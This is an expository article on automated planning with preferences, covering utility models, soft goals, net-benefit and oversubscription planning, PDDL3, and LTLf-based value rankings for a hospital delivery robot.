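Bringing out the blood (p) and beginning the operation (q) is a goal, because doing both is better than any of the three alternatives. Neither is a goal by itself, because bringing out the blood makes things worse if the operation hasn't begun, and beginning the operation without the blood also makes things worse.

A classical planner can split the goal safely, since it returns a plan only if the whole goal holds at the end. But if a plan fails partway through, or a planner gives credit for each part it achieves, the hospital could end up with outcome 3 or 4 when doing nothing would have been better.

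Doyle and colleagues prove that if two simple conditions about separate facts are both goals, then satisfying both is a goal, and so is satisfying at least one. It is less safe to infer from a combined goal that each of its parts is a goal.

### The case for goals and the case against

Haddawy and Hanks give three everyday instructions that a simple goal can't express: to finish by noon, although slightly late would be acceptable; to fetch three books from the library, or the other two if somebody has borrowed one; and to run some errands while saving fuel, which is expensive. These instructions involve partial success or a trade-off, and a goal only separates success from failure.

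Builders of practical planners have long known that goals leave out some preferences. *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992) reports that builders commonly add numbers to the goals, such as a value for each goal, a cost for each action and a penalty for ending far from the goal. The resulting planner may work well, but if the numbers have no precise meaning, nobody can tell whether they are consistent with each other or would suit a different problem.

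A full utility function would solve this, but someone would have to specify how good every possible history is, and even the robot in the corridor has too many to list. The planner would also lose the guidance that a goal gives to its search. In the worst case, a utility function is a black box that takes two finished histories and returns the better one. Haddawy and Hanks point out that the planner then has to build complete plans, work out what each would lead to and compare the results, with no way to tell whether a partial plan is promising or how to improve a bad one.

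Goals also make it easy to know when to stop, whereas a planner that wants the best plan must first rule out everything better.

These advantages probably explain much of the popularity of simple goals in the 1990s, when 55 of the 67 papers in Haddawy and Hanks's survey used them. Of the other twelve, eight used extended goals of the kind Haddawy and Hanks proposed. But decision-theoretic planning was growing. It aims for plans with high expected utility instead of plans guaranteed to achieve a goal (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks 1999). Much of that work used Markov decision processes, which usually attach rewards to single steps.

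### Deadlines and partial success

Haddawy and Hanks wanted a utility function that could express trade-offs but still had goals in it for a planner to use. In its simplest form, their model is a weighted sum:

U(history) = k₁U₁(history) + … + kₙUₙ(history) + kᵣUᵣ(history)

Each Uᵢ measures how well the history achieves one goal, and Uᵣ measures how sparingly it uses resources such as fuel and money. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one thing the agent would give up for another.

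A sum like this is right only if the worth of one goal doesn't depend on how well the agent achieves the others. "Have the truck fuelled" and "have the truck loaded" don't meet this condition, because a loaded truck without fuel is useless. They belong together as one goal, with its own scale of partial success. "Have the truck clean" and "have the truck at the depot" can meet it even if the only road to the depot is muddy, because the mud makes it hard to achieve both goals but doesn't change what either is worth.

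The model allows a single goal to be partly satisfied. For the goal of having block B on top of a red block, Haddawy and Hanks suggest a score of 1.0 if the block underneath is red, 0.7 if it is another colour, and 0 if B isn't on anything. The goal of having the truck loaded and fuelled scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the model can still represent classical all-or-nothing goals where they fit.

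Deadlines work in a similar way. In one example, a truck delivers tomatoes to a warehouse, and lateness matters more with each minute. Put on a convenient scale, each ton is worth 40 points if it arrives in the first minute, 39 in the second, and so on down to 1 in the fortieth. After that it is worth nothing. Compare two plans that both deliver two tons:

- The first plan has a 50% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute (80 points) and a 50% chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes (79 points). Its expected score is 79.5.
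- The second plan has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute (80 points) and a 60% chance of delivering both in the second (78 points). Its expected score is 78.8.

The first plan is better, but a planner whose only goal was to have two tons in the warehouse would have no reason to choose it.

The numbers come from questions about gambles. An interviewer might ask how large a guaranteed delivery would be just as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. If the answer is two tons, then two tons are worth half as much as four. Haddawy and Hanks accept that it is partly a matter of judgement whether their assumptions suit a particular person and problem, and they treat checking those assumptions as part of building the model.

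A planner can sometimes rule out plans before it has any exact numbers. In another version of the tomato problem, the truck can take a mountain road or a valley road. With a closed truck, both roads deliver all the tomatoes undamaged, but the valley road takes longer and uses more fuel, so the planner can drop that plan whatever the weights are. Haddawy and Hanks show that this kind of reasoning cuts the number of possible plans from 41 to 13, even though all-else-equal comparisons leave many pairs of outcomes unranked.

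### A planner for soft deadlines

*Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) presents PYRRHUS, a planner built around a restricted form of this model. Like a classical planner, it assumes no uncertainty. Each goal has a weight and a deadline. Achieving the goal by the deadline earns full credit, and after that the credit falls or stays the same as the delay grows. Using more of a resource lowers the plan's value.

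PYRRHUS starts with an empty plan, then adds actions and decides their order step by step. It still uses the goals to find actions that might be useful. Unlike a classical planner, it can't stop at the first plan that achieves the goals, because another plan may take less time or use fewer resources.

To avoid building every plan, the planner uses a method called *branch and bound*. For each unfinished plan, it works out the earliest time each goal could come true and the least fuel and money the finished plan could use. Together these give an upper bound on the value of any completion of the plan. If the planner already has a complete plan worth 7, and an unfinished plan includes a detour so long that no completion could be worth more than 6, it can discard the unfinished plan and all its completions, because none of them can be the best plan.

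Williamson and Hanks tested PYRRHUS on 13 cargo-delivery problems in a simulated transport network, varying the deadlines, resource costs and weights. Their six search rules were good enough to solve all 13 as ordinary goal problems. Haddawy and Hanks report that the same rules also helped PYRRHUS find the best plan, and generally sped it up more than they sped up the ordinary search. Their explanation is that the rules led quickly to a plan that achieved the goal, and that this plan's high value let PYRRHUS discard many others.

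Finding the best plan was sometimes easier than finding any plan, when the deadline was so early that every plan would miss it to some degree. When the deadline was late enough for any reasonably short plan to meet it, finding the best plan was consistently harder. This is probably because under an early deadline every extra minute lowers a plan's value, so slow plans soon fall below the best one found, while under a late deadline many plans finish on time and differ only in their use of resources. Haddawy and Hanks call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one small set of problems with search rules written for that domain. It shows that optimising isn't always harder than achieving a goal, but not how often it is easier.

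## Weighted goals traded against costs

A planner can weigh goals against the cost of reaching them using only the final state, the total cost of the actions, and a numerical value for each goal, without examining the whole history. A *hard goal* must be achieved for a plan to count as a solution, as with every goal in classical planning. A *soft goal* is optional, but adds to the plan's score if it holds in the final state.

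*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) addresses soft goals because of planning problems at NASA. Telescopes such as Hubble receive many more requests than they can fulfill, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks geologists want it to study. Most planners of the time were of little use for these problems because they reported failure unless they could achieve the entire goal.

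In the same year, van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues, in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, studied a version of the problem in which each plan's score is its *net benefit*:

net benefit(plan) = Σ worth(p) − cost(plan)

Here *p* ranges over the soft goals that are true in the final state. Suppose a courier has two parcels. Parcel A is worth 10 and costs 12 to deliver, and parcel B is worth 8 and costs 3. Delivering both in one trip costs 14, one less than making two separate trips.

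| Delivered | Worth | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if B is worth only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| A and B | 18 | 14 | 4 | −2 |

The best plan delivers only B. If B is worth only 2, the best plan is to do nothing, although both deliveries are possible. In either case, a classical planner with the goal of delivering both parcels would return a plan that costs 14.

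The planner can't decide about each parcel separately, because the parcels share a trip. If A were worth 11.5 and B 2.8, delivering either one alone would lose money (−0.5 for A and −0.2 for B), but delivering both would gain 0.3.

In the hospital corridor, a cost-optimal planner with no other way through sounds the horn, however much that action costs. If *destination* is instead a soft goal worth 20 and *move* costs 1, a horn cost of 10 gives the delivery a net benefit of 9, and the robot goes ahead. A horn cost of 20 makes the net benefit −1, and the robot stays where it is.

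### A budget instead of a price

Net benefit makes sense only if worth and cost are in the same unit. For a courier, both can be money, but a rover uses battery charge to gain scientific knowledge, and it is hard to say how much charge a photograph is worth.

*Oversubscription planning*, Smith's version of the problem, avoids that question. The planner receives a budget and looks for the plan with the greatest total worth among those whose cost stays within it. With the original parcels, the answer depends on the budget as follows:

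| Budget | Best plan |
|---|---|
| less than 3 | deliver nothing |
| at least 3, less than 12 | deliver B |
| at least 12, less than 14 | deliver A |
| 14 or more | deliver both |

With a budget of 13, the planner delivers A alone, which has the lowest net benefit of the four options. The table would stay the same if B were worth only 2. Unspent budget has no value here, so any delivery within the budget is better than none.

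Speck gives an example with both kinds of goal. The hard goal is for a rover to end up at a certain place with its drone on board. On the way, the drone can photograph two sites, worth 10 and 15. Photographing both would use 24 units of battery, but the drone has only 20. The best plan uses 18 units and photographs only the site worth 15.

### Turning soft goals into hard ones

Net-benefit planning looks like a new kind of problem, in which the planner has to choose a set of goals as well as a way to achieve them. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that it isn't. (The paper first appeared in 2009.) They translate any net-benefit problem into a classical problem with action costs, as follows:

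1. Add a fact *normal-mode*, true at the start, and make it a precondition of every original action.
2. Add a free action *end*, which makes *normal-mode* false and a new fact, *end-mode*, true. Nothing makes *normal-mode* true again, so no original action can follow *end*.
3. For each soft goal *p*, add a fact *settled-p*, false at the start, and make it a hard goal.
4. For each soft goal, add a free action *collect-p*. It requires *end-mode*, and it requires *p* to be true and *settled-p* to be false. It makes *settled-p* true.
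5. For each soft goal, add an action *forgo-p*, which costs as much as *p* is worth. It has the same preconditions and effect as *collect-p*, except that *p* must be false.

Any hard goals in the original problem stay as they are. Every plan for the new problem then consists of some original actions, followed by *end*, followed by one *collect* or *forgo* action for each soft goal. For the parcels, the costs are:

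| Delivered | Original actions | *forgo-A* | *forgo-B* | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A | 12 | – | 8 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 10 | – | 13 |
| A and B | 14 | – | – | 14 |

The cheapest plan delivers only B, which is also the plan with the highest net benefit. To see why the two always agree, let W be the total worth of all the soft goals, achieved or not. The new plan costs as much as the original actions plus the worth of every soft goal they fail to achieve:

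cost(new plan) = cost(plan) + worth of the goals not achieved

= cost(plan) + W − worth of the goals achieved

= W − net benefit(plan)

W is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest cost has the highest net benefit. For the plan that delivers only B, the calculation is 18 − 5 = 13.

The *end* action stops the planner from collecting credit for a soft goal too early. Suppose another soft goal is to have the van in the depot at the end of the day, and the van starts there. Without *end*, the planner could collect the credit in the morning and then leave the van across town.

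The order of the *collect* and *forgo* actions does not affect the cost, but ten soft goals can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix one order in advance by requiring each soft goal to be settled before the next.

The translation also covers penalties and soft goals that combine several facts, such as having a truck both loaded and fuelled. A penalty of 10 for ending in a state where *dangerous* is true becomes a soft goal, worth 10, of ending in a state where it is false. This adds 10 to every plan's score, so their ranking does not change.

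### What the new goal guarantees

The translated problem is an ordinary classical problem, so a sound and complete planner keeps both guarantees on it. If the original problem had no hard goals, the planner always achieves its goal, because it can apply *end* at once and then collect or forgo each soft goal. The action *forgo-A* makes *settled-A* true exactly when parcel A is still in the depot, so soundness guarantees only that the plan settles every parcel, not that it delivers them.

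The translation moves the preferences from the goal to the costs. A planner that ignores costs could return *end*, *forgo-A*, *forgo-B*, which is a correct plan for the translated problem, even when delivering B is better. Only a planner that minimises cost is sure to find the best plan for the original problem.

Benton, Do and Kambhampati found that a planner built for soft goals did better than a cost-based planner that used an earlier version of the translation. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to the cost-based planner's heuristic, which provided little information about costs, so the planner returned plans that forgo every soft goal. The comparison also didn't use the fixed order, which made the cost-based planner's search needlessly large.

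### Testing the translation

The 2008 International Planning Competition's *Net Benefit Satisficing track* set the objective as total utility minus total cost, and a companion track required optimal plans. Keyder and Geffner used the optimal track's 180 problems, 30 in each of six domains. Three planners had competed on the original problems, and Keyder and Geffner ran cost-optimal classical versions of those planners on the translated problems, using the competition's machines and its limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory.

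| Planner | Original problems solved | Translated problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 71 | ran on only three domains |
| Mips-XXL | 55 | 50 |
| HSP\* | 49 | 71 or 78, depending on the version |

Gamer solved 47 translated problems and 42 originals on the three domains where both of its versions could run. HSP\* improved most, but its soft-goal version used a crude method that computed an optimal plan for roughly every possible subset of the soft goals. The classical versions also used a different search algorithm. Mips-XXL did slightly worse after the translation. These results show that a planner with no special provision for soft goals can match or beat planners built for them, though not that translating a problem makes it easier. Researchers can therefore apply progress on ordinary cost-based planning to problems with soft goals.

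In a second experiment, planners had to find good plans but didn't have to prove they were the best. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem, on 110 problems from four domains, and the best plans they found were compared. LAMA, a classical planner running on the translated problems, found the best plan or tied for it on 97 problems according to the results table, or 98 according to the text. The three planners that worked directly with soft goals did so on 34, 10 and 7. According to Speck, the translation has since become the most common way to handle net benefit in practice.

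### Preferences in PDDL3

PDDL3, a 2006 extension of the standard planning language, allows problem files to include soft goals, called *preferences*. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) quotes a definition of a preference as a condition that the user "would prefer to see satisfied" but will give up if it costs too much or conflicts with something else.

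Each preference has a name, and the file can refer to it in a formula for the planner to minimise. The expression *is-violated* is 1 if a preference about the final state fails and 0 if it holds. For the parcels, the formula would be:

10 × is-violated(A delivered) + 8 × is-violated(B delivered) + total cost

This comes to 18, 20, 13 and 14 for the four plans, the same as in Keyder and Geffner's translation. A PDDL3 weight is in effect the penalty for not achieving a soft goal. PDDL3 also allows preferences about what happens during a plan, which require ranking whole histories.

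A final-state model can account for some facts about the past if the problem file records them, as *annoyed* does for the hospital robot. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) uses this approach to plan the order in which to apply updates to a system. Safety requirements are hard constraints, but an engineer may also prefer one update to come before another. If a plan applies them in the wrong order, a fact called *violated* becomes true, and the planner can't extend the plan until it adds an action that, like *forgo*, carries a penalty.

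All of this assumes somebody can supply the weights. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) assumes that users can't, because their preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit a utility function. Its planning problems have hard goals, unweighted soft goals and a budget. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users also make the choice, with explanations of which goals conflict.

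### Searching within a budget

Keyder and Geffner's translation doesn't carry over directly to oversubscription planning. It adds the worth of the skipped goals to the cost of the actions, but the rover's budget limits only battery charge, and skipping a photograph uses none.

Deciding whether some plan within the budget reaches a given total worth is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. In *Oversubscription Planning* (2014), Aghighi and Jonsson show how to translate this problem efficiently into deciding whether an ordinary plan exists. But Speck considers it unknown whether oversubscription planning, which measures worth and cost in different units, can express more than classical planning.

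Some results suggest that the budget makes the problem harder. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* restricts how many values each variable can take and how the variables can depend on each other. Optimal oversubscription planning stays hard under even the strictest of these restrictions, while some of the restrictions that make classical planning easy also make net-benefit planning easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for problems with limited budgets, equally valuable goals and equal action costs. There, oversubscription planning falls into a class that researchers believe to be easier, and net-benefit planning doesn't.

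#### Choosing the goals first

A simple method is to go through the goals from most to least important and keep each one that can still be achieved along with those already kept. Smith finds this reasonable for a satellite that can turn from one target to the next at little cost. It works badly for a rover, because the cost of reaching a rock depends on where the rover is coming from.

In Smith's example, a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving from the starting point to either of two rocks takes 4 units, and driving from one rock to the other takes 2. A photograph takes 1 and a sample takes 3. If the planner estimates each experiment from the starting point, a photograph of either rock uses 5 units and a sample of the first rock uses 7. Any two of these add up to more than 8, so the rover seems to have enough energy for only one. But it can photograph and sample the first rock (4 + 1 + 3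 = 8), or photograph both rocks (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8).

Smith's method uses the *orienteering problem*, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a network of cities. The planner estimates the cost of each experiment without travel, adds the travel costs between sites, and solves the resulting orienteering problem. The solution is only advice on which experiments to do and in what order, because the simplified problem leaves out some interactions. For example, two experiments might share the work of extending the rover's arm, or one might need daylight.

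Other planners estimate the cost of goals with relaxed plans, which ignore the facts that actions make false. Olaya, Riddle and Barley (2025), in *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning*, point out that these estimates are often too low, so the planner selects too many goals. Computing them can also use up all the available time. The researchers tried making estimates only when the planner needed them, and basing them on real plans. Estimates based on real plans led to better first solutions, but the advantage shrank when the planners had more time to improve their answers.

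#### Finding the best plan

To be sure of finding the best plan, a planner can use branch and bound, the method behind PYRRHUS. The bound is the greatest total worth a branch could reach within the remaining budget. Suppose the courier has a budget of 13, and the planner has already found the plan that delivers A, worth 10. On another branch, the courier delivers B first and has 10 left, but delivering A would cost another 11. That branch can be worth at most 8, so the planner drops it.

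Muller and Karpas (2018), in *Automated Tactical Decision Planning Model with Strategic Values Guidance for Local Action-Value-Ambiguity*, narrow the search by comparing what each action gains with what it gives up. An action's *net utility* is the worth of the facts it makes true minus the worth of the facts they replace. If a truck gains 2 by reaching a town and loses 1 by burning fuel, the drive has a net utility of 1. Any plan that improves on the initial state can end with an action of positive net utility, because the planner can cut whatever follows the last such action without losing any worth or raising the cost.

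Speck and Katz use symbolic search, which handles large sets of states at once. Their planner works through all the states it can reach at each cost, records the best ones, and stops when the budget runs out or it finds a state of the highest possible worth. They tested it on 1,667 tasks, each with budgets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the cost of the best known plan for the full goal. It solved 3,929 of the resulting 6,668 problems, compared with 3,524 for the best planner that examines states one at a time. That planner used no heuristic, and the versions with heuristics solved fewer. Speck attributes this to the difficulty of making a heuristic for oversubscription planning both informative and quick to compute.

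The number of problems solved fell from 1,271 with the smallest budget to 802 with the largest. A larger budget allows more possible plans, so the planner has more to rule out before it can prove that one is the best.

#### Cutting down an existing plan

Sometimes the budget shrinks after planning. In space operations, a command sequence may have already passed strict safety checks, and operators may prefer skipping a few tasks to uploading an unchecked plan. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) look for the most valuable plan that fits the new budget and contains only actions from the old plan, in the same order.

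This restriction makes the problem easier in theory. A shortened plan is never longer than the original, so a proposed answer is quick to check, and the problem is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. It is still hard because it includes the subset sum problem. If every parcel is worth exactly what it costs to deliver, deliveries worth 100 fit within a budget of 100 if and only if some of the costs add up to exactly 100.

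Del Toro and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables. One variable for each action records whether to keep it, and the inequalities ensure that every kept action still has its preconditions. They tested this on 266 plans, with goals worth between 1 and 10 and budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of each plan's cost. A leading symbolic planner for oversubscription problems, working on a translation of the same task, solved 169, 156 and 154 respectively. The integer program solved 255 at every budget, and a refined version solved all 266. The refined version records a fact only at the points in the plan where an action changes it, which removed at least 86% of the variables in every domain. It solved plans of up to 3,537 actions, while the symbolic planner solved none much longer than 450.

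However, a shortened plan can be worse than a new one. If the courier's trip to deliver both parcels reaches B by way of A's address, dropping parcel A may leave the long drive in the plan, although a new plan could deliver B at a cost of 3.

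## Ranking whole histories by the values they satisfy

The net benefit of a plan depends only on its final state and its total cost. That is enough for delivering parcels, but someone who wants a robot never to endanger anyone cares about every state along the way, including those whose effects are gone by the end. Grandi and colleagues, who devised the hospital robot, therefore write each value as a condition on the whole history and rank plans by which conditions their histories satisfy.

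### Values as temporal formulas

The conditions are formulas of *LTLf*, linear temporal logic over finite traces. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs, which may run for ever, and LTLf is the version for histories that end. Its formulas combine the facts of the planning model with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators:

- X φ ("next φ") holds at a moment if there is a next state and φ holds in it.
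- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a moment if ψ holds then or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that, starting from the present one.

Most everyday values need only two abbreviations. With ⊤ for a condition that is true in every state, they are

F φ = ⊤ U φ ("eventually φ")

G φ = ¬F¬φ ("always φ")

A history satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the history's first state. So *destination* by itself means that the robot is at its destination at the start, and F *destination* means that it is there at some moment. FG *destination* means that from some moment on it is always there, which in a finite history means that it is there in the final state. Any classical goal can therefore be expressed as a value by putting FG in front of it.

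The paper misprints the definition of "always", giving G φ as ¬(⊤ U φ), which means "never φ". Under that definition, the value G¬*dangerous* would require being dangerous at every moment. The correct definition is "not eventually not φ", as above, and the paper's examples all use G in this sense. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) repeats the misprint but fixes a smaller error in the definition of "until", which had left out the present moment.

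The language can also express rules about timing. For example, Grandi and colleagues mention the value of closing external doors immediately after opening them if the weather is cold. A formula for this could be G((*cold* ∧ *open*) → X¬*open*), where → means "if … then". Because X requires a next state, a plan that ends with the door open on a cold day violates the value.

The hospital robot has two values, never to be dangerous and never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals of its own, which Grandi and colleagues call desires: to reach its destination, and to do so without delay. Starting from the blocked corridor, its two plans satisfy the following formulas:

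| Formula | (ask, move), anywhere | (horn, move), away from the theatre | (horn, move), near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬*dangerous* | yes | yes | no |
| G¬*annoyed* | yes | no | no |
| F *destination* | yes | yes | yes |
| F(*destination* ∧ ¬*delayed*) | no | yes | yes |

Any history that satisfies the last formula also satisfies the one above it, so the two formulas give three grades of history. A history satisfies both if the delivery is prompt, only one if it is late, and neither if there is no delivery.

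### Moral conflict

Sat(Ω, π) is the set of formulas in Ω that the history of plan π satisfies. A *moral conflict* occurs when no plan of any length satisfies every formula in Ω. The term covers all conflicts between an agent's values, including values that aren't moral.

If we count the blocked robot's goals among its values, it is in a moral conflict, because asking makes the delivery late and the horn annoys someone. In an empty corridor there is no conflict, because the plan (move) satisfies all four formulas.

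Some conflicts don't depend on the initial state. Suppose we want the robot to visit its destination and finish somewhere else. None of its actions takes it away from the destination, so no plan can do this from any starting point. Grandi and colleagues call this a *physical* conflict, since the description of the actions serves as the robot's laws of nature. A robot that could drive back would not have the problem. Reaching the destination and never being there is a *logical* conflict, because no robot could do both, whatever actions it had.

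When values conflict, an agent can set some aside until a plan can satisfy the rest. This alone doesn't narrow the choice, because every plan, even standing still, satisfies some set of values and gives up the others. A sensible agent would give up as little as possible. It could look for a set that no plan can add to without losing a value, or for a set with as many values as possible.

Both of these rules have the same weakness. If the two values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and the agent can satisfy only one, neither rule favours keeping the human alive, because each choice satisfies one value and violates the other.

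### Two rankings by level

Following the philosopher Isaac Levi, Grandi and colleagues let less important values serve only as tie-breakers. They sort the values into levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important in Ω₁. They define two versions of a lexicographic ranking over these levels, which differ in how they compare two plans within a level:

- The *qualitative* ranking compares sets. At the first level where the two plans satisfy different sets of values, one plan is better if its set contains all of the other's and more. If neither set contains the other, the plans are incomparable.
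- The *quantitative* ranking compares numbers. At the first level where the two plans satisfy different numbers of values, the plan with the higher number is better.

The quantitative ranking can compare any two plans. It agrees with the qualitative ranking whenever that one places one plan above another, because a set that strictly contains another has more members.

Under both rankings, a plan is dominated if another plan satisfies all the same values and at least one more. This rules out (ask, horn, move), in which the robot sounds its horn at someone who has already moved. Away from the theatre, that plan satisfies only G¬*dangerous* and F *destination*. The plan (ask, move) satisfies both of these and G¬*annoyed*, so it is better however we arrange the levels.

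In an example from the 2023 paper, the ranking of values changes the best plan for a childcare robot that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The most important level has two values, that Adam ends up with at least one toy and that Beth does. The second level is property, which requires that nobody ever moves a toy belonging to someone else. The third is equality, which requires that both children end up with the same number of toys. If the robot holds the only toy, its best option is to give it to one of the children. If we swap the first and last levels, its best option is to keep the toy, since the children are then equal with none each.

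Suppose that Beth has the only toy and the children do nothing. The robot can leave the toy with her or give it to Adam. At the first level, the first plan satisfies Beth's value and the second satisfies Adam's. Neither plan's set of satisfied values contains the other's, so the qualitative ranking never reaches the value about property, and taking the toy is non-dominated. Under the quantitative ranking, each plan scores one at the first level, and the value about property breaks the tie in favor of leaving the toy with Beth.

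The quantitative ranking has a different weakness, because its counts depend on how the values are written. When the hospital robot is away from the theatre and its four formulas are on a single level, each of its two plans satisfies three of them. If we then add a second formula for prompt delivery, worded slightly differently, (horn, move) wins by four to three, although nobody's values have changed. Grandi and colleagues also think that incomparability can be useful in ethical dilemmas. That seems right when the planner can pass the choice to a person, but a robot acting alone still has to choose what to do.

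### The degree of morality

The robot's two values already have an order, with danger on the first level and annoyance on the second. The remaining question is where to put its own goals. Grandi and colleagues let a number μ, the agent's *degree of morality*, decide this. The goals go in at level μ, and any values at that level or below move down by one. With m levels of values, μ can be anything from 1 to m + 1, so the hospital robot has three possible degrees:

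| Degree of morality | Order of levels | Better plan away from the theatre | Better plan near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | danger, annoyance, goals | (ask, move) | (ask, move) |
| 2 | danger, goals, annoyance | (horn, move) | (ask, move) |
| 1 | goals, danger, annoyance | (horn, move) | (horn, move) |

Away from the theatre, neither plan is dangerous. If the goals rank last, the robot chooses the less annoying plan and asks politely. If the goals rank second, prompt delivery matters more than avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds its horn. Grandi and colleagues suggest this ranking for an urgent delivery to an operation already under way. Next to the theatre, the horn is dangerous, and avoiding danger ranks first, so the robot asks politely even if the delivery is urgent.

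At degree 1, the robot would sound the horn even beside the theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3, so that its goals can never override safety.

"Degree of morality" is a slightly odd name for μ in this example, because a patient in surgery is a moral reason to hurry, yet the model represents the emergency by making the robot less moral. The modeller could instead add the patient's safety to the robot's values. But μ is convenient, since a hospital can keep the same values for every delivery and change only μ when one is urgent.

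### Weights that reproduce the levels

If w(φ) is the positive weight of value φ, a weighted ranking scores plan π as follows:

score(π) = Σ w(φ), over all φ in Sat(Ω, π)

Adding up weights and comparing levels look like rival methods, but the right weights reproduce the quantitative ranking exactly. Suppose there are m levels, with at most N values on each. Give every value on level k the weight

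(N + 1)^(m − k)

Let level k be the first on which two plans satisfy different numbers of values. The better plan satisfies at least one more value there, which gains it at least (N + 1)^(m − k) points. The most it could lose on all the lower levels together is

N × [(N + 1)^(m − k − 1) + … + (N + 1) + 1] = (N + 1)^(m − k) − 1

The loss is always at least one point smaller than the gain, so the better plan also has the higher score. If two plans satisfy equal numbers of values on every level, their scores are equal. The score is a number written in base N + 1, with one digit for each level, so the larger of two scores is the one with the larger digit in the first place where they differ.

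The hospital robot has three levels once its goals are in place, and at most two formulas on a level. Its weights are therefore 9, 3 and 1 from the top level down:

| Degree of morality | (ask, move), anywhere | (horn, move), away from the theatre | (horn, move), near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 | 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
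| 1 | 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 | 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The higher score picks out the same plan as before in all six cases.

No set of weights can fully reproduce the qualitative ranking, because that ranking leaves some pairs of plans incomparable, while any two numerical scores can be compared. The match with the quantitative ranking also depends on each plan's outcome being certain. When a planner averages scores over several possible histories, a small chance of losing 9 points can lower the average less than a sure loss of 1 point.

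### The choice between levels and weights

In the 2023 paper, Grandi and colleagues explain that they avoided weights to guarantee that their most important values, such as safety, would never lose out to many lesser ones, such as politeness. The calculation above shows that steep enough weights give the same guarantee. Their reason therefore counts against weights picked by feel, but not against adding up weighted values in general.

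Levels are still easier to maintain than weights, because nobody has to recalculate anything when someone adds goals. Suppose a hospital uses the weights 9, 3 and 1 with the robot's two goals on the bottom level, and someone later adds two more there. The four goals are now worth 4 points together, enough to outweigh the 3 points for never annoying anyone. To restore the guarantee, the hospital has to change the weights to 25, 5 and 1.

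A ranking by levels also makes choices easy to explain. Whenever one plan is better than another, it is better because of a single level, so the explanation for asking instead of using the horn can be as short as "the horn would have annoyed someone". With a weighted score, the explanation may have to include every value on which the plans differ.

One argument for weights concerns values that an agent can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree, which Grandi and colleagues acknowledge their model handles less well. The value G¬*annoyed* fails as soon as the robot annoys one person, and further annoyance makes no difference. So (horn, horn, move) satisfies the same formulas as (horn, move), and the two plans rank equally. A penalty for each blast would rank (horn, move) higher. Some models with levels can also do this. According to the 2023 paper, a 2016 model by Dennis and colleagues tracks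 repeated violations, but only of values that concern single actions.

Weights also allow one value to compensate for another. Suppose that one blast of the horn would make ten deliveries prompt instead of late. If avoiding annoyance ranks above the goals, the robot asks and all ten are late. If the goals rank above avoiding annoyance, it sounds the horn even for a single delivery. Neither order lets it sound the horn for ten deliveries but not for one. With a weight of 3 for annoying nobody and 1 for each prompt delivery, the robot sounds the horn only if more than three deliveries depend on it.

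Grandi and colleagues want to prevent exactly this kind of compensation when safety is at stake. It is harder to see why politeness should have the same protection. A mixture would serve the hospital better than either extreme, with danger on its own level and weights for everything below it.

### Recording progress on each value

A search through states can't rank histories directly, because two histories can satisfy different values and still reach the same state. The usual fix is to add facts to the state that record the relevant parts of the history, as *annoyed* does in the hospital example.

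The standard planning language has had names for common conditions of this kind since PDDL3. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed that users should be able to state both hard and soft constraints on the structure of a plan. Four of the operators correspond to the following formulas and records:

| PDDL3 operator | LTLf formula | What the planner records | Satisfied if, at the end |
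|---|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | *broken* becomes true when p is false | *broken* is false |
| sometime p | F p | *seen* becomes true when p is true | *seen* is true |
| sometime-after p q | G(p → F q) | *owed* becomes true when p holds without q, and false when q holds | *owed* is false |
| sometime-before p q | ¬(¬q U p) | *seen* becomes true when q is true; *broken* becomes true if p holds when q has not held earlier | *broken* is false |

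More complicated formulas need more records. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, keep the number small by writing conditions about the past instead of the future. Their language replaces "next" with "yesterday" and "until" with "since". The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ held at some moment and φ has held at every moment after it. A planner can update it from one state to the next with the rule

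φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous moment.

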